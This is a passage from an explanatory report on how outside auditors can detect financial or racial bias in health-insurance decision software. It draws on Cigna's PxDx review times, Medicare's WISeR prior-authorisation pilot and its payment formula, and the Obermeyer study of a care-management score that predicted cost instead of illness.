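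Reading a sample of the denials, including those nobody appealed, avoids most of these problems. The Inspector General did this for denials from 2019, and the subcommittee reports that 13% of the refused requests in the sample met Medicare's coverage rules. That figure covers many kinds of care and is not specific to nH Predict, but it is far below 90%. LeadingAge says the Inspector General now plans to review case files on nursing-home and similar care, which could give a comparable figure for the disputed denials.

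### Cigna's PxDx and the 1.2-second review

The time a reviewer spends on each case is another kind of evidence. Patrick Rucker, Maya Miller and David Armstrong used it in *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023), an investigation of another large US insurer for the news organisation ProPublica. Cigna's PxDx system, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis", checks whether the diagnosis on a bill is on the company's list of acceptable reasons for the test or treatment. If it isn't, the system sets the claim aside for refusal, and a company doctor signs off.

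According to the reporters, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims in this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. A former Cigna doctor told them that the doctors signed refusals in batches, taking about ten seconds to sign 50.

Nobody can open and read a patient's file in 1.2 seconds, so the timing is strong evidence that the doctors signed without using medical judgement and that the software's rule effectively made the decisions. An outsider can conclude this without seeing the rule or asking anyone for their reasons. Because 1.2 seconds is an average, a few claims could have been reviewed carefully, but spending two minutes on each of just 1% of the claims would have used up the entire 100 hours.

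Timing doesn't show that the refusals were wrong. If a plan covers a test for only five conditions and the bill lists a sixth, a doctor would have to refuse the claim even after studying the file for an hour. Speed doesn't reveal a financial motive either, since software can approve claims just as quickly. Any bias towards saving money would be in Cigna's list of acceptable diagnoses. The ProPublica reporters found a 2014 document in which Cigna considered adding a test of the nervous system to PxDx. Cigna estimated that this would add about 17,800 refusals a year and save about $2.4 million, and it expected only 5% of patients to appeal. An outside auditor could look for this kind of choice by checking whether Cigna applies its strictest lists to the procedures on which it spends most, and whether clinical guidelines support those lists.

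Cigna replied that the press had misrepresented a simple sorting tool. It says PxDx uses no artificial intelligence, matches billing codes for common, inexpensive procedures and helps doctors get paid faster. According to Cigna, the check takes place after treatment, so it denies nobody care, and a doctor who used the wrong code can resubmit the bill. Cigna also says these refusals make up less than 1% of its claims.

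This answers the charge that PxDx stops people from getting treatment, which is an important difference from nH Predict, where the alleged harm is that patients' care ends. But patients may still have to pay the bill. Nick van Terheyden, a doctor whose case was part of the ProPublica investigation, owed about $350 for a vitamin D test until an outside reviewer ruled in his favour. Cigna's reply also does not explain how a doctor could make a medical judgement in 1.2 seconds, which is too short a time. If no judgement is needed because a code mismatch is enough to refuse a claim, the doctor's signature serves no medical purpose.

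In the Lokken case, records of how long doctors spent on each review could matter more than any denial rate, because the surviving claims depend on whether doctors made the coverage decisions, as UnitedHealth said in its documents they would. The plaintiffs' case would be stronger if naviHealth's medical directors typically ended coverage within seconds of opening a patient's file, and weaker if they typically took 20 minutes, unless they spent that time looking for reasons to agree with nH Predict's forecast.

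## Medicare's WISeR pilot, which pays reviewers from the savings

Traditional Medicare, the government-run alternative to Medicare Advantage, has rarely required prior authorisation, which makes doctors ask permission before treating a patient. In 2023 the requirement applied to less than 1% of spending on Part B, which covers doctors' services and outpatient care, according to Ohio State University's *New Medicare coverage model broadens prior authorization requirements*. On 1 January 2026 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, began a six-year pilot called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction Model (WISeR), which extends prior authorisation in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. CMS chose one technology company to review requests in each state, encouraged the companies to use AI, and pays them a published percentage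 of what Medicare saves when they refuse requests.

The pilot covers 41 types of service, according to Brown University's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (2026). The most common is the epidural steroid injection, a treatment for back pain. Others listed in Axios' *Medicare's prior authorization has doctors on edge* (2025) include skin substitutes, keyhole surgery for knee arthritis and deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease.

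A doctor can request approval in advance, or treat the patient first and let the company review the claim before Medicare pays it. The company should normally decide within three days, or two if waiting could endanger the patient. A clinician must review a request before the company can refuse it. The doctor can resubmit a refused request any number of times and ask to discuss it with a clinician who has relevant expertise. But Cigna's 1.2-second reviews showed that a clinician's involvement guarantees little unless someone also records how long the review took.

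### What a refusal is worth

CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026) gives the payment for each refused request:

payment = 25% × benchmark × (1 − discount) × quality multiplier

The benchmark is what Medicare typically pays in that area for a visit that includes the service, excluding the patient's share. The discount is the percentage of 2025 claims for the service in that state that Medicare refused as medically unnecessary. It stops the companies from taking credit for savings Medicare was already making. The quality multiplier is 100%, 95% or 90%, depending on a score that reflects accuracy and timeliness.

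For a hypothetical service with a benchmark of $1,000 and a discount of 10%, a company with a top quality score earns 0.25 × $1,000 × 0.9 × 1 = $225 for refusing the service and nothing for approving it. G is therefore −$225 in the decision rule B + λG > T. If the doctor treats the patient first, the amount of the refused claim replaces the benchmark in the formula.

The company loses its payment for a refusal if it approves a resubmission made within 120 days or if an appeal of the refused claim succeeds. It also gets no extra payment for reviewing resubmissions. CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* presents these rules as a reason to decide correctly the first time. They discourage refusals that a doctor is sure to contest and win, but if the doctor gives up, the company is paid the same whether the refusal was right or wrong. Even if every refusal brought one resubmission, and each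 extra review cost the company $50, a doubtful refusal worth $225 would be profitable on average if it had more than a 22% chance of standing.

The quality score is a weak deterrent too. A company that falls from the best score to the worst loses 10% of its payments, which it could recover by issuing about 11% more refusals. CMS has stronger powers, since it can audit decisions, withhold payment entirely and remove a company from the pilot.

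### The arguments and the first months

The government defends the pilot mainly as a way to reduce waste, which CMS estimates at 25% of US health spending. *Fraud Prevention or Administrative Burden?* (AcademyHealth and Yaver, 2026), which is otherwise critical of the pilot, explains that traditional Medicare pays a fee for each service, so doctors can earn more by doing more. CMS also says that Medicare's coverage rules have not changed. If the companies apply those rules correctly, they will refuse only care that Medicare was never supposed to pay for.

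Critics object mostly to the payment and to the delays. Medicare could have had the same reviews without giving the reviewers a financial stake in the outcome, because it reimburses the regional contractors that normally process its claims for what their reviews cost. Hanson makes this comparison in the Newsweek article *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*, which also reports a legal objection. In May 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded that the document launching WISeR "effectively transfers decision-making authority" over certain claims to the companies, and that CMS should have sent the document to Congress before the pilot took effect.

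The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, sued CMS for records of the pilot and published about 1,000 pages in September 2026. Writing for the group in *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment*, Cohen (2026) said the records show widespread delays and denials, and reports of harm to patients. Further records released in October contained letters CMS had sent to four of the six companies between January and March. By Hanson's account of the letters, Genzeon in New Jersey had 459 cases awaiting a decision letter, some for as long as 23 days, Zyter in Arizona had sent no decision letters, and Innovaccer in Ohio had missed an extended deadline for opening its online portal. Genzeon and Zyter blamed a rushed start and said they had fixed most of the problems.

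These delays may have hurt patients, but they are poor evidence of a bias towards money, because a company earns nothing from a request it has not decided. CMS's letter to Virtix Health in Washington is more relevant because it mentions "denial patterns that raise questions" about whether the company was following the pilot's guidance. The letter doesn't establish that any particular denial was wrong.

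In April the Washington State Hospital Association surveyed 16 hospitals. They reported that approval alone now took four to eight weeks for procedures they had previously completed in about two weeks. Hospitals lose income when Medicare refuses these procedures, so they too have an interest in the result, but appointment records could confirm or refute their reports.

In June the House Appropriations Committee approved a spending bill that would have cut off the pilot's funding, but the bill stalled. In July the Senate voted 46–50 against taking up a resolution to repeal the pilot. The temporary law that funds the government expires on 11 December 2026, so the next spending bill could still end the pilot.

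### Comparing the pilot states with the rest

If injections fall in the pilot states after January, the reviews may be responsible, or injections may be falling everywhere. Difference-in-differences accounts for a general decline by subtracting the change in places without the policy from the change in places with it. The numbers below are invented and show injections per 10,000 patients.

| | Before | After | Change |
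|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot states | 100 | 90 | −10 |
| Other states | 80 | 88 | +8 |
| Difference between the changes | | | −18 |

The method assumes that without the reviews, injections in the pilot states would have risen by 8, as they did in the other states, to 108. The actual figure of 90 is 18 lower, or about 17% below what was expected. Looking only at the pilot states would suggest that the reviews prevented 10 injections, and comparing the two groups only after the start would suggest that they prevented none, since the pilot states still give slightly more.

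Hannah Neprash of the University of Minnesota and Michael Barnett of Brown University used this design in an October 2026 study in the medical journal JAMA. They compared monthly use of the services in the six states with use elsewhere, from two years before the pilot began to six months after. The University of Minnesota's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot test led to an immediate drop in use* calls the study the first evidence on the pilot's effects. Epidural steroid injections fell 15% relative to the trend in other states, and use of the other services fell about 20%.

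Before adjustment, injections fell by 7% in the pilot states but rose by 14% in the comparison states, according to *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care* (Levin-Scherz, 2026), from a doctor's newsletter on employers' health plans. A before-and-after comparison of the pilot states alone would therefore have found less than half of the effect that the study reports.

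To check whether the reviews explain the difference between the two groups of states, Neprash and Barnett looked at services that CMS had planned to include in WISeR and then left out. If something else was reducing this sort of care in the pilot states, these services should have fallen too, but they showed no statistically significant change. The unadjusted figures are a little less reassuring, because these services fell 2% in the pilot states and rose 5% elsewhere. That 7-point gap could be due to chance, but if it reflects a real difference in trend, it would account for a third of the 21-point gap in injections.

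The assumption could also fail for other reasons. According to Levin-Scherz, the pilot states had chronically high rates of these procedures, and unusually high rates often drift back towards the average on their own. Doctors might also have hurried patients into treatment in December 2025 to avoid the new rules, which would have made the drop in January look larger. Price changes are a particular problem for studies of spending. KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare's New WISeR Model* found that skin substitutes account for the vast majority of spending on the pilot's services, and CMS changed how it pays for them nationwide when the pilot began. A nationwide change cancels out of the comparison only if it affects both groups of states equally.

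The effect on injections shrank from about 21% in the first three months to 9% in the next three, while the effect on the other services shrank from 21% to 18%. The University of Minnesota suggests that companies and doctors may have needed time to get the new process working, or that doctors learned how to meet the requirements. Barnett raises the possibility that, if doctors mostly learned to write better requests, the pilot could create a lot of paperwork while changing little about who gets treated.

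Doctors may also request less care. Suppose that doctors in a pilot state used to give 100 injections a month. After the reviews begin, they request 85 and the company approves 83. The company has refused only 2.4% of requests, yet injections have fallen by 17%. Difference-in-differences captures the whole fall, whereas counting refusals captures only 2 of the 17 missing injections. But doctors never requested the other 15, and the company earns nothing from those, so a large fall in use doesn't by itself show that the payment formula is distorting decisions.

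Denial rates will become even harder to interpret as CMS exempts doctors from review. To qualify for an exemption, a doctor must have submitted at least 10 requests and had at least 90% of them approved. Once these doctors leave, the denial rate among those who remain will rise even if the companies judge every request as before.

As Neprash says, the study does not show whether the lost care was wasteful or necessary. It also cannot separate the effect of the reviews from the effect of paying reviewers out of the savings, because every pilot state got both at once. Separating them would require some states where reviewers earn a flat fee.

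### Comparing plans by who pays the claims

Private insurance already allows this sort of comparison. Many large US employers self-fund their health plans, paying workers' medical bills themselves and hiring an insurer to process the claims. The same insurer also sells ordinary policies, under which it pays the bills with its own money. Refusing a $4,000 operation saves the insurer about $4,000 under an ordinary policy, but under a self-funded plan it saves the employer that money instead.

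If the insurer uses the same software and medical criteria for both kinds of plan, an auditor can compare its decisions about the same treatment for similar patients. Suppose it refuses 14% of requests for knee scans under its own policies and 9% under self-funded plans (again, invented figures). The gap would suggest that the insurer's own costs affect its decisions. The evidence would be stronger if the gap widened for expensive treatments, since a positive λ has more effect when more money is at stake.

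The two groups of patients may differ, however. Self-funding is more common among large employers, whose workers may be healthier or have better doctors, and an employer that pays its own claims can often choose what its plan covers. A stronger test would follow employers that switch from an ordinary policy to self-funding while keeping the same insurer. The workers and their doctors stay largely the same, but the insurer no longer pays the bills. A difference-in-differences analysis would compare these employers with ones that did not switch.

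Finding no gap wouldn't clear the insurer, because it might apply one strict set of criteria to everyone to avoid the expense of running two. The comparison would then not detect a threshold set to save the insurer money, since that threshold would affect patients in self-funded plans too.

A gap also doesn't show which decisions were wrong. *Kraft Heinz, Ralph Lauren among large employers suing UnitedHealth* (Emerson, 2026) reports that the two companies and four other employers sued UnitedHealth in October 2026 over alleged improper approvals of claims and undisclosed fees in their self-funded plans. These employers accuse UnitedHealth of approving too much care when they bear the cost, whereas the Lokken plaintiffs accuse it of refusing too much when it pays for the care itself. Neither group has proved its case, but both accusations could be true of a company that follows its own financial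 interest. An administrator whose fees grow with the amount it pays out gains from approving claims, so G becomes positive and the expected error reverses. In the knee scan example, the 9% refusal rate might be too low rather than the 14% rate too high.

### Re-reading a random sample

An auditor has to read the patients' files to tell which rate is closer to right. In a blinded re-review, the auditor draws a random sample of refusals, including those nobody appealed, and asks independent clinicians whether each request met the coverage rules. The auditor first removes the original decision, the insurer's name and anything that shows who would have paid. The sample should also include approved requests, because clinicians who know they are reading only refusals know what the insurer decided. Including approvals also helps the auditor find requests that were wrongly approved, such as those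 the employers allege.

The reviewers should judge each file twice, first with only what the insurer had when it decided, then with the patient's full record. If a request fails the first reading and passes the second, the patient needed the care but the doctor left something out of the request. Appeal results mix these cases with mistakes by the insurer.

The Inspector General's study of Medicare Advantage refusals from 2019, published in 2022, is a model for this kind of audit. Its figure of 13% wrongly refused is too old to say much about the software that insurers use today, but it is still useful for planning a new audit. The number of files needed to estimate a share *p* to within a margin *m*, with 95% confidence, is

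n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / m²

For a share of 13% and a margin of 3 percentage points, this is 3.84 × 0.13 × 0.87 / 0.0009, or about 483 files. The number hardly depends on how many refusals the insurer issued, as long as it issued many thousands. Separate estimates for the six WISeR companies would take about 2,900 files in total. Narrowing the margin to 1 point would take about 4,350 files per company, because a margin one-third as wide requires nine times as many files.

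An audit of this size could also test whether the WISeR payment formula affects a company's decisions. With the same discount and quality score, a company earns 20 times as much for refusing a service with a $20,000 benchmark as for refusing one with a $1,000 benchmark. If this influences its decisions, a larger share of its refusals should be wrong among the services that pay best. Comparing denial rates would not be enough, because doctors may make weaker requests for some expensive services. The auditor would need about 820 refusals each from the higher-paying and lower-paying services to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between error rates of 13% and 18%.

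Reading more files will not correct for the reviewers' own mistakes. Suppose 13% of refusals were wrong, and the reviewers recognise 90% of these but also judge 5% of the correct refusals to be wrong. They will report that about 16% of refusals were wrong (0.9 × 13% + 0.05 × 87%). Having two clinicians read each file independently helps to show how large this problem is. The sample also leaves out patients whose doctors never made a request. To find them, the auditor would have to search medical records for people who met the coverage rules and went untreated.

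### Agreement with the insurer's reviewers

Companies that sell review software often have a standard that is easier to obtain, the decisions of the people who already do the work. Selvaraj, Mahmoud and Iravane (2026) used it to evaluate their own company's product in *Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System*. Anterior's software reads a patient's records, applies the insurer's criteria and recommends either approval or further review by a person, never denial. The team compared the software's recommendations with the decisions of experienced nurses who had used the same records and criteria in 7,166 real cases, and counted each disagreement as an error.

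The error rates for different groups of patients were close.

| Comparison | Error rates |
|---|---|
| Women and men | 5.8% and 6.3% |
| Aged 22–50 and 51 or over | 5.8% and 6.3% |
| Non-white and white | 6.7% and 7.3% |
| Lower and higher income (judged by type of insurance) | 5.9% and 5.7% |

Selvaraj and colleagues decided in advance to accept a difference of up to 5 percentage points. That margin is generous when the usual error rate is about 6%, since one group could have nearly twice the error rate of another and still pass. The results for sex and age do not depend on this margin, because the data ruled out differences of more than about 2 points. For race, only 920 patients' records had the necessary information. After adjusting for the criteria used and the patient's sex, the difference could have been anywhere from −4.7 to 5.5 points, which the researchers rightly call inconclusive.

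They sensibly chose to compare error rates rather than approval rates, because medical need can differ between groups. But the combined error rate gives equal weight to an unnecessary referral to a person, which delays care, and an approval the nurse would not have given. If women had 5% unnecessary referrals and 1% mistaken approvals, and men had the reverse, both groups would have a 6% error rate even though the software treated women worse.

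Using the nurses as the standard creates a more serious problem for anyone looking for a financial bias, because it rewards software for sharing the nurses' bias and penalises it for correcting that bias. Suppose that the medical evidence supports a scan for each of 100 patients, but the insurer's criteria lead its nurses to hold back 20 of the scans. Software that copies the nurses scores 100%, although it is wrong about 20 patients. Software that follows the evidence approves all 100 scans and scores 80%, because 20 of its correct approvals are counted as errors.

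Selvaraj and colleagues acknowledge that the nurses' decisions may be biased. They control for the insurer's criteria, which makes the comparison between groups of patients fairer but cannot reveal bias in the criteria themselves. Anterior could check for that by having outside clinicians review a random sample of the same files using guidelines that no insurer wrote.

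## The care-management score that predicted cost instead of illness

Many US hospitals run care-management programmes that give patients with complicated illnesses dedicated nurses, extra appointments and help coordinating their treatment. Places are expensive, so hospitals use software to find the patients who need them most. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, examined one of the most widely used scores and found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. The software did not use race as an input. It predicted how much each patient would cost in the following year, and hospitals used this prediction to measure how much help the patient needed.

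The researchers did not name the product, but the Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* (2019) identified it as Impact Pro, sold by Optum, a division of UnitedHealth Group. By industry estimates, hospitals and insurers apply tools of this type to about 200 million Americans a year.

Obermeyer and colleagues studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 white primary care patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The hospital bore some of the financial risk of these patients' care under their insurance contracts, so it had a financial reason to prevent expensive emergencies. A score in the top 3% automatically marked a patient for enrolment in the care-management programme, and a score above the 55th percentile prompted the patient's doctor to consider the programme.

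### Why the software predicted cost

Cost is a convenient proxy target. Insurers already record it for every patient, whereas health has no single agreed measure. Sicker patients usually cost more to treat, and hospitals run these programmes partly to reduce spending. Other developers also chose cost, and when the Society of Actuaries compared ten widely used algorithms, it judged them by how accurately they predicted it.

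Patients who cost the same are not always equally ill. Among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than white patients. All of them had insurance, so Obermeyer and colleagues considered other explanations, including difficulty getting to appointments, less trust in the health system and doctors treating Black patients differently.

The problem would not have shown up in simple averages. Black patients in the study cost more ($8,442 a year against $7,540) because they had more chronic illnesses (1.9 on average against 1.2). Their average score was also slightly higher, at the 52nd percentile against the 50th. Their scores were too low only relative to how ill they were.

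### How the researchers found the bias

The researchers grouped patients by score and used health records to count each patient's active chronic conditions in the year the score was meant to predict. At the 97th percentile, the cutoff for automatic enrolment, Black patients had 26.3% more conditions than white patients. Blood pressure readings and laboratory results also showed that Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score, with more severe diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia.

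They then repeated the comparison using costs, and most of the difference disappeared.

| Patients with similar scores | Black | White |
|---|---|---|
| Chronic conditions at the enrolment cutoff | 4.8 | 3.8 |
| Cost at the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Cost in the top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |

An auditor who checked the score only against cost would have passed it. Anterior runs the same risk by using nurses' decisions as its standard.

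To measure the effect on enrolment, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a correction. They replaced healthier white patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally sick. This raised the share of Black patients among those automatically selected from 17.7% to 46.5%. No real score could be expected to do this well, because the simulation used illnesses that doctors recorded after the software had produced its scores.

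The next experiment better shows what a different score could achieve. The researchers trained three new models, again without using race, that differed only in the target they predicted. The table shows what share of each outcome occurred among the 3% of patients with the highest scores, and how many of those patients were Black.

| Target | Total costs | Avoidable costs | Chronic conditions | Black patients |
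|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Only the target differed between the models, so it must explain why the share of Black patients nearly doubled. The table is also evidence that total cost wasn't chosen to save as much money as possible. Care management saves money mainly by preventing emergencies, and the model trained on avoidable costs was better at finding the patients who would have those costs. A hospital that cared only about its budget should have preferred that model, which would also have selected more Black patients.

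Doctors' judgement corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Picking patients at random from those with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and picking the ones with the worst predicted health would have given 26.9%.

### What the study needed besides the scores

Obermeyer and colleagues needed each patient's score, race and health records for their main finding, but not access to the software. Insurance claims let them compare costs as well. They also knew the software's inputs and what its maker had trained it to predict, and they argue that outsiders without such information can only guess at the cause of a disparity.

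In this case the guess would have been a good one, because a score that predicts cost about equally well for both groups but understates illness in one of them was probably built to predict cost. An outsider with the claims data could have repeated the retraining experiment without the maker's code. The researchers had no contact with the maker until they had finished, but they needed a hospital willing to share its patients' records.

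Coston (2026), in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, turns this kind of guess into a statistical test. The auditor chooses an outcome the score should predict and one it should not, adjusts the score to fit each as well as possible, and compares the remaining errors. The score passes only if its errors are clearly smaller for the intended outcome. An auditor could use "among the sickest 3%" as the intended outcome and "among the most expensive 3%" as the unintended one. A failure would not be conclusive, since the test can miss a real difference. Illness and cost also overlap so much that the test might need a large sample. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* suggests that a large sample may not be necessary. Its method, AEquity, compared the same three targets using 1,024 patients, 3% of the available data,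 to find the one that produced the least bias.

A paired test changes one feature of a case and leaves the rest alone. Changing only race would not have revealed the problem, because the software did not use race and the score would have stayed the same.

### The outcome test and the trouble with averages

The researchers used an outcome test, which compares what later happened to groups of patients whom a system scored or treated alike. An auditor can look for financial bias by grouping patients according to how much the operator gains or loses from treating them. If an insurer holds expensive patients to a stricter standard, those it approves should benefit more from treatment than the cheaper patients it approves.

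But comparing the average benefit in each group can give the wrong answer. Suppose an insurer approves an operation whenever the patient has at least a 40% chance of benefiting, regardless of price. Two hospitals each send it 200 requests.

| | Cheaper hospital | Dearer hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with a 30% chance (refused) | 100 | 100 |
| Patients with a 50% chance (approved) | 80 | 20 |
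| Patients with a 90% chance (approved) | 20 | 80 |
| Approved patients who benefit | 58 of 100 | 82 of 100 |
| Patients with a 50% chance who benefit | 40 of 80 | 10 of 20 |

The insurer applies the same threshold to everyone, but the more expensive hospital has more patients who are far above it. Comparing the averages, 58% and 82%, can therefore give the false impression that the insurer demands more of patients at that hospital. Statisticians call this problem inframarginality.

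Averages can also hide a real bias. Suppose the insurer raises the threshold to 60% for the more expensive hospital only, and approves 40 patients there with a 70% chance of benefiting and 60 with a 90% chance. On average, 82 of them benefit. At the cheaper hospital, it approves 20 patients with a 50% chance and 80 with a 90% chance. On average, 82 of them benefit too, so the averages match even though the thresholds differ.

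The remedy is to compare patients whom the system only just approved. In the table, half of these patients benefit at each hospital, which correctly shows that the insurer treats the hospitals alike. Obermeyer and colleagues did the same by comparing patients at the 97th percentile, right at the cutoff.

In principle, this comparison can also measure λ without the auditor having to submit invented cases. The insurer in the first worked example has a threshold of 6 months of health and a λ of half a month per $1,000. It approves a $1,000 operation only if the patient gains more than 6.5 months, and a $4,000 operation only if the patient gains more than 8. Among patients who only just qualify, those who have the $4,000 operation gain 1.5 months more than those who have the $1,000 one. Dividing this by the $3,000 difference in price gives half a month per $1,000, which is λ.

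An auditor can easily find the patients near the threshold when the system produces a score. When it only approves or refuses, the auditor has to estimate each case's strength from records that may be incomplete, as Abaluck and colleagues did for lung scans. There may also be few patients to compare. The hospital study covered about 100,000 patient-years, but a band one percentile wide contains only about 1,000, of which probably fewer than 200 came from Black patients.

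### When outcomes mislead

Treatment can change the outcome the auditor uses as a standard. Suppose that patients with a certain score have a 30% chance of going into hospital, and care management halves it. Only 15% of the enrolled patients will go into hospital, so the score will seem to have exaggerated their risk, when the programme actually reduced it. Obermeyer and colleagues ran checks that ruled out a large effect of this kind, and enrolled patients made up only 1.3% of their data.

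Outcomes may also be missing for the patients an auditor cares about. The care-management study largely avoided this problem because the hospital kept treating and recording patients whether or not they entered the programme. When an insurer refuses care, the outcomes are usually missing, as in the growth hormone case. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) calls the general problem selection bias, in which the available data differ systematically from the full population. An outcome test on approved patients can show that an insurer approves care that does little good, but it can't directly show how many refused patients would have benefited.

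Some refused patients get the care anyway by paying for it themselves or winning an appeal, but they are probably not typical, since they tend to have more money or stronger cases. Comparing reviewers gives better evidence if the insurer assigns requests to them more or less at random. Suppose a lenient reviewer approves 900 of 1,000 requests and 540 of those patients benefit, while a strict reviewer approves 800 of a similar 1,000 and 500 benefit. The lenient reviewer's extra 100 approvals produced 40 extra successes, so about 40% of the patients on whom the two disagree would benefit. This assumes that the lenient reviewer would approve everyone the strict one does. The method can't estimate how many of the 100 patients refused by even the lenient reviewer would benefit, and it doesn't work if software makes every decision by the same rule.

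Health records can also understate illness, because a patient has to see a doctor to get a diagnosis. Black patients in the hospital study made fewer outpatient visits than white patients (4.3 a year versus 4.9), although they had more chronic conditions and went to the emergency room almost twice as often. If their doctors missed more illnesses as a result, the true gap in health at the cutoff was larger than 26.3%. Laboratory results only partly solve this problem, since they also require a visit.

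Death rates depend on the quality of care as well as on how ill patients were at the start. Survival can also be a poor target, though it looks like a safer standard because everyone's death is recorded.

### What changed after 2019

When Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the algorithm's maker, it repeated their analysis on its own national data, covering nearly 3.7 million commercially insured patients, and confirmed the result. By its measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. Together they tried a new target that combined predicted health with predicted cost, leaving the rest of the method unchanged, and the excess fell 84%, to 7,758. They planned to build the improvement into a later version, but the study was published before that could happen, so the 84% reduction comes from an experiment rather than from use in hospitals.

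In October 2019, New York's insurance and health regulators wrote to UnitedHealth, telling it to show that the algorithm did not discriminate or stop using it. The company publicly defended the model, replying that it was "highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do", according to the Star Tribune. The study supports this claim, but the claim doesn't answer the objection to using predicted cost to decide who needed help. Among users of such scores, eight of the largest US health insurers and two major hospitals declined to comment for Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*.

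The Hierarchical Condition Category (HCC) score, one of the most important US health scores, still predicts a person's spending, using age, sex and diagnoses. Medicare uses it to adjust what it pays Medicare Advantage plans for each member. Parikh, Linn and colleagues (2025), in *Unfairness toward rural beneficiaries in Medicare's hierarchical conditions categories score*, tested it on the 2018–2019 records of 4.2 million people in traditional Medicare. For rural patients who also had Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes, the score predicted average spending of $12,810, but actual spending averaged $11,599. For other rural patients, it predicted $8,112, and actual spending averaged $7,924.

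The score is therefore too high for rural patients when judged by spending, but looks too low when judged by deaths. The team trained a separate model to predict deaths from the same information, and 17% more rural patients died than it predicted, compared with 4% fewer urban patients. Parikh and colleagues suggest that rural patients see doctors less often, so some of their illnesses never enter the records. Worse treatment could also raise the death rate among equally ill people, and the data can't separate the two explanations. Either way, an insurer could profit from enrolling rural patients, because Medicare would pay it for more care than they typically receive.

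A more accurate cost prediction can make this problem worse. *A Machine Learning Model to Improve Risk Adjustment Accuracy in Medicare* (Shenfeld, Warrenburg and colleagues, 2026) describes Franklin, a model built from the same types of information as the HCC score. The correlation between predicted and actual rankings of patients by future cost was 0.61 for Franklin and 0.41 for HCC. Franklin also put 15.8% of Black patients and 22.9% of Hispanic patients in the lowest tenth of predicted costs, compared with 10.1% and 12.2% under HCC. These shares almost exactly match actual spending, so Franklin is accurate as a predictor of cost. But if some of those patients cost little because they struggle to get care, a payment formula based on Franklin would treat their low spending as a sign of low need. Shenfeld and colleagues warn that greater accuracy may not improve care for these groups.

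Correcting for the problem need not reduce accuracy much. In *Algorithms to Improve Fairness in Medicare Risk Adjustment*, Reitsma, McGuire and Rose (2025) estimated how much more Medicare would spend on minority patients if they used as much care as white patients with similar recorded health. The figure for Black patients was $518 a year. Adding these amounts to the payment formula lowered the share of spending variation it explained by at most 0.1 percentage points, from 12.7% to 12.6%. The spending estimate is probably too low, because it compares people with the same number of diagnosed conditions, so it misses undiagnosed illness. The extra money would also go to the insurer, and the formula can't ensure that the insurer spends it on those patients.

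For care management, even a perfect measure of illness might be the wrong target. A nurse's phone call can't always help the sickest patients, and some already have specialists coordinating their treatment. *Comparing Alternative Approaches to Care Management Prioritization* (Sheth, Anders and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of ranking high-risk Medicaid patients in Washington State. Some clinics ranked them by their predicted risk of emergency visits and hospital stays, and others by how much the programme was likely to reduce that risk. The top thirds of the two rankings shared only about a fifth of their patients. Clinics that ranked by benefit had 92 fewer visits per 1,000 patients per month than expected, a fall of about half.

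That result seems too large for the ranking alone to explain. The programme reached only 31% of the patients, and their visits fell by about 208 per 1,000 a month. Averaged over all patients, that accounts for roughly 64 of the 92 avoided visits. The other 28 would have to come from patients the programme never reached, which suggests that the clinics differed in some other way. Sheth and colleagues did not assign clinics at random, and all but one of the researchers work for Waymark, which runs the programme and earns its income from the savings. The study also doesn't test cost as a target, since its comparison score predicted hospital and emergency visits.

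## Surgical recommendations tested with paired patients

Surgery is a good place to look for the influence of payment, because the medical evidence often doesn't settle whether to operate. Surgeons once routinely treated arthritic knees by arthroscopy, cleaning out the joint through small cuts. A trial of 180 patients, published by Moseley and colleagues in the New England Journal of Medicine in 2002, found that this relieved pain no better than a sham operation. In 2016 the same journal published two conflicting trials of spinal fusion, which joins bones in the back. One, with 247 patients, found no benefit from adding fusion to a simpler operation for a narrowed spinal canal. The other, with 66 patients, found a modest benefit. Some caesarean sections are plainly necessary, but when labour is merely slow, good obstetricians may disagree about whether to perform one.

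Human doctors respond to payment in cases like these. *Do Physicians' Financial Incentives Affect Medical Treatment and Patient Health?* (Clemens and Gottlieb, 2014) studied a 1997 change in how Medicare adjusts doctors' fees by region, which changed fees for reasons unrelated to patients' health. On average, a 2% rise in fees led doctors to provide 3% more care, and elective procedures such as cataract surgery responded most strongly. *Physicians Treating Physicians* (Johnson and Rehavi, 2016) found that mothers who were doctors were almost 10% less likely to have a caesarean than other mothers. Financial incentives strongly affected the caesarean rate among the other mothers but had little effect among mothers who were doctors, which suggests that payment matters most when the patient can't judge the advice.

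Software trained on such doctors' records can inherit the effect. If the records show how each patient was insured, a model may learn that well-insured patients have more operations and repeat the pattern. If the records omit payment, the model still learns from operations that surgeons did partly for the fee, and may recommend surgery too readily for everyone. A paired test can catch a model that recommends surgery more often for well-insured patients, but not one that recommends it too often for everyone.

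### Dental software sold on income

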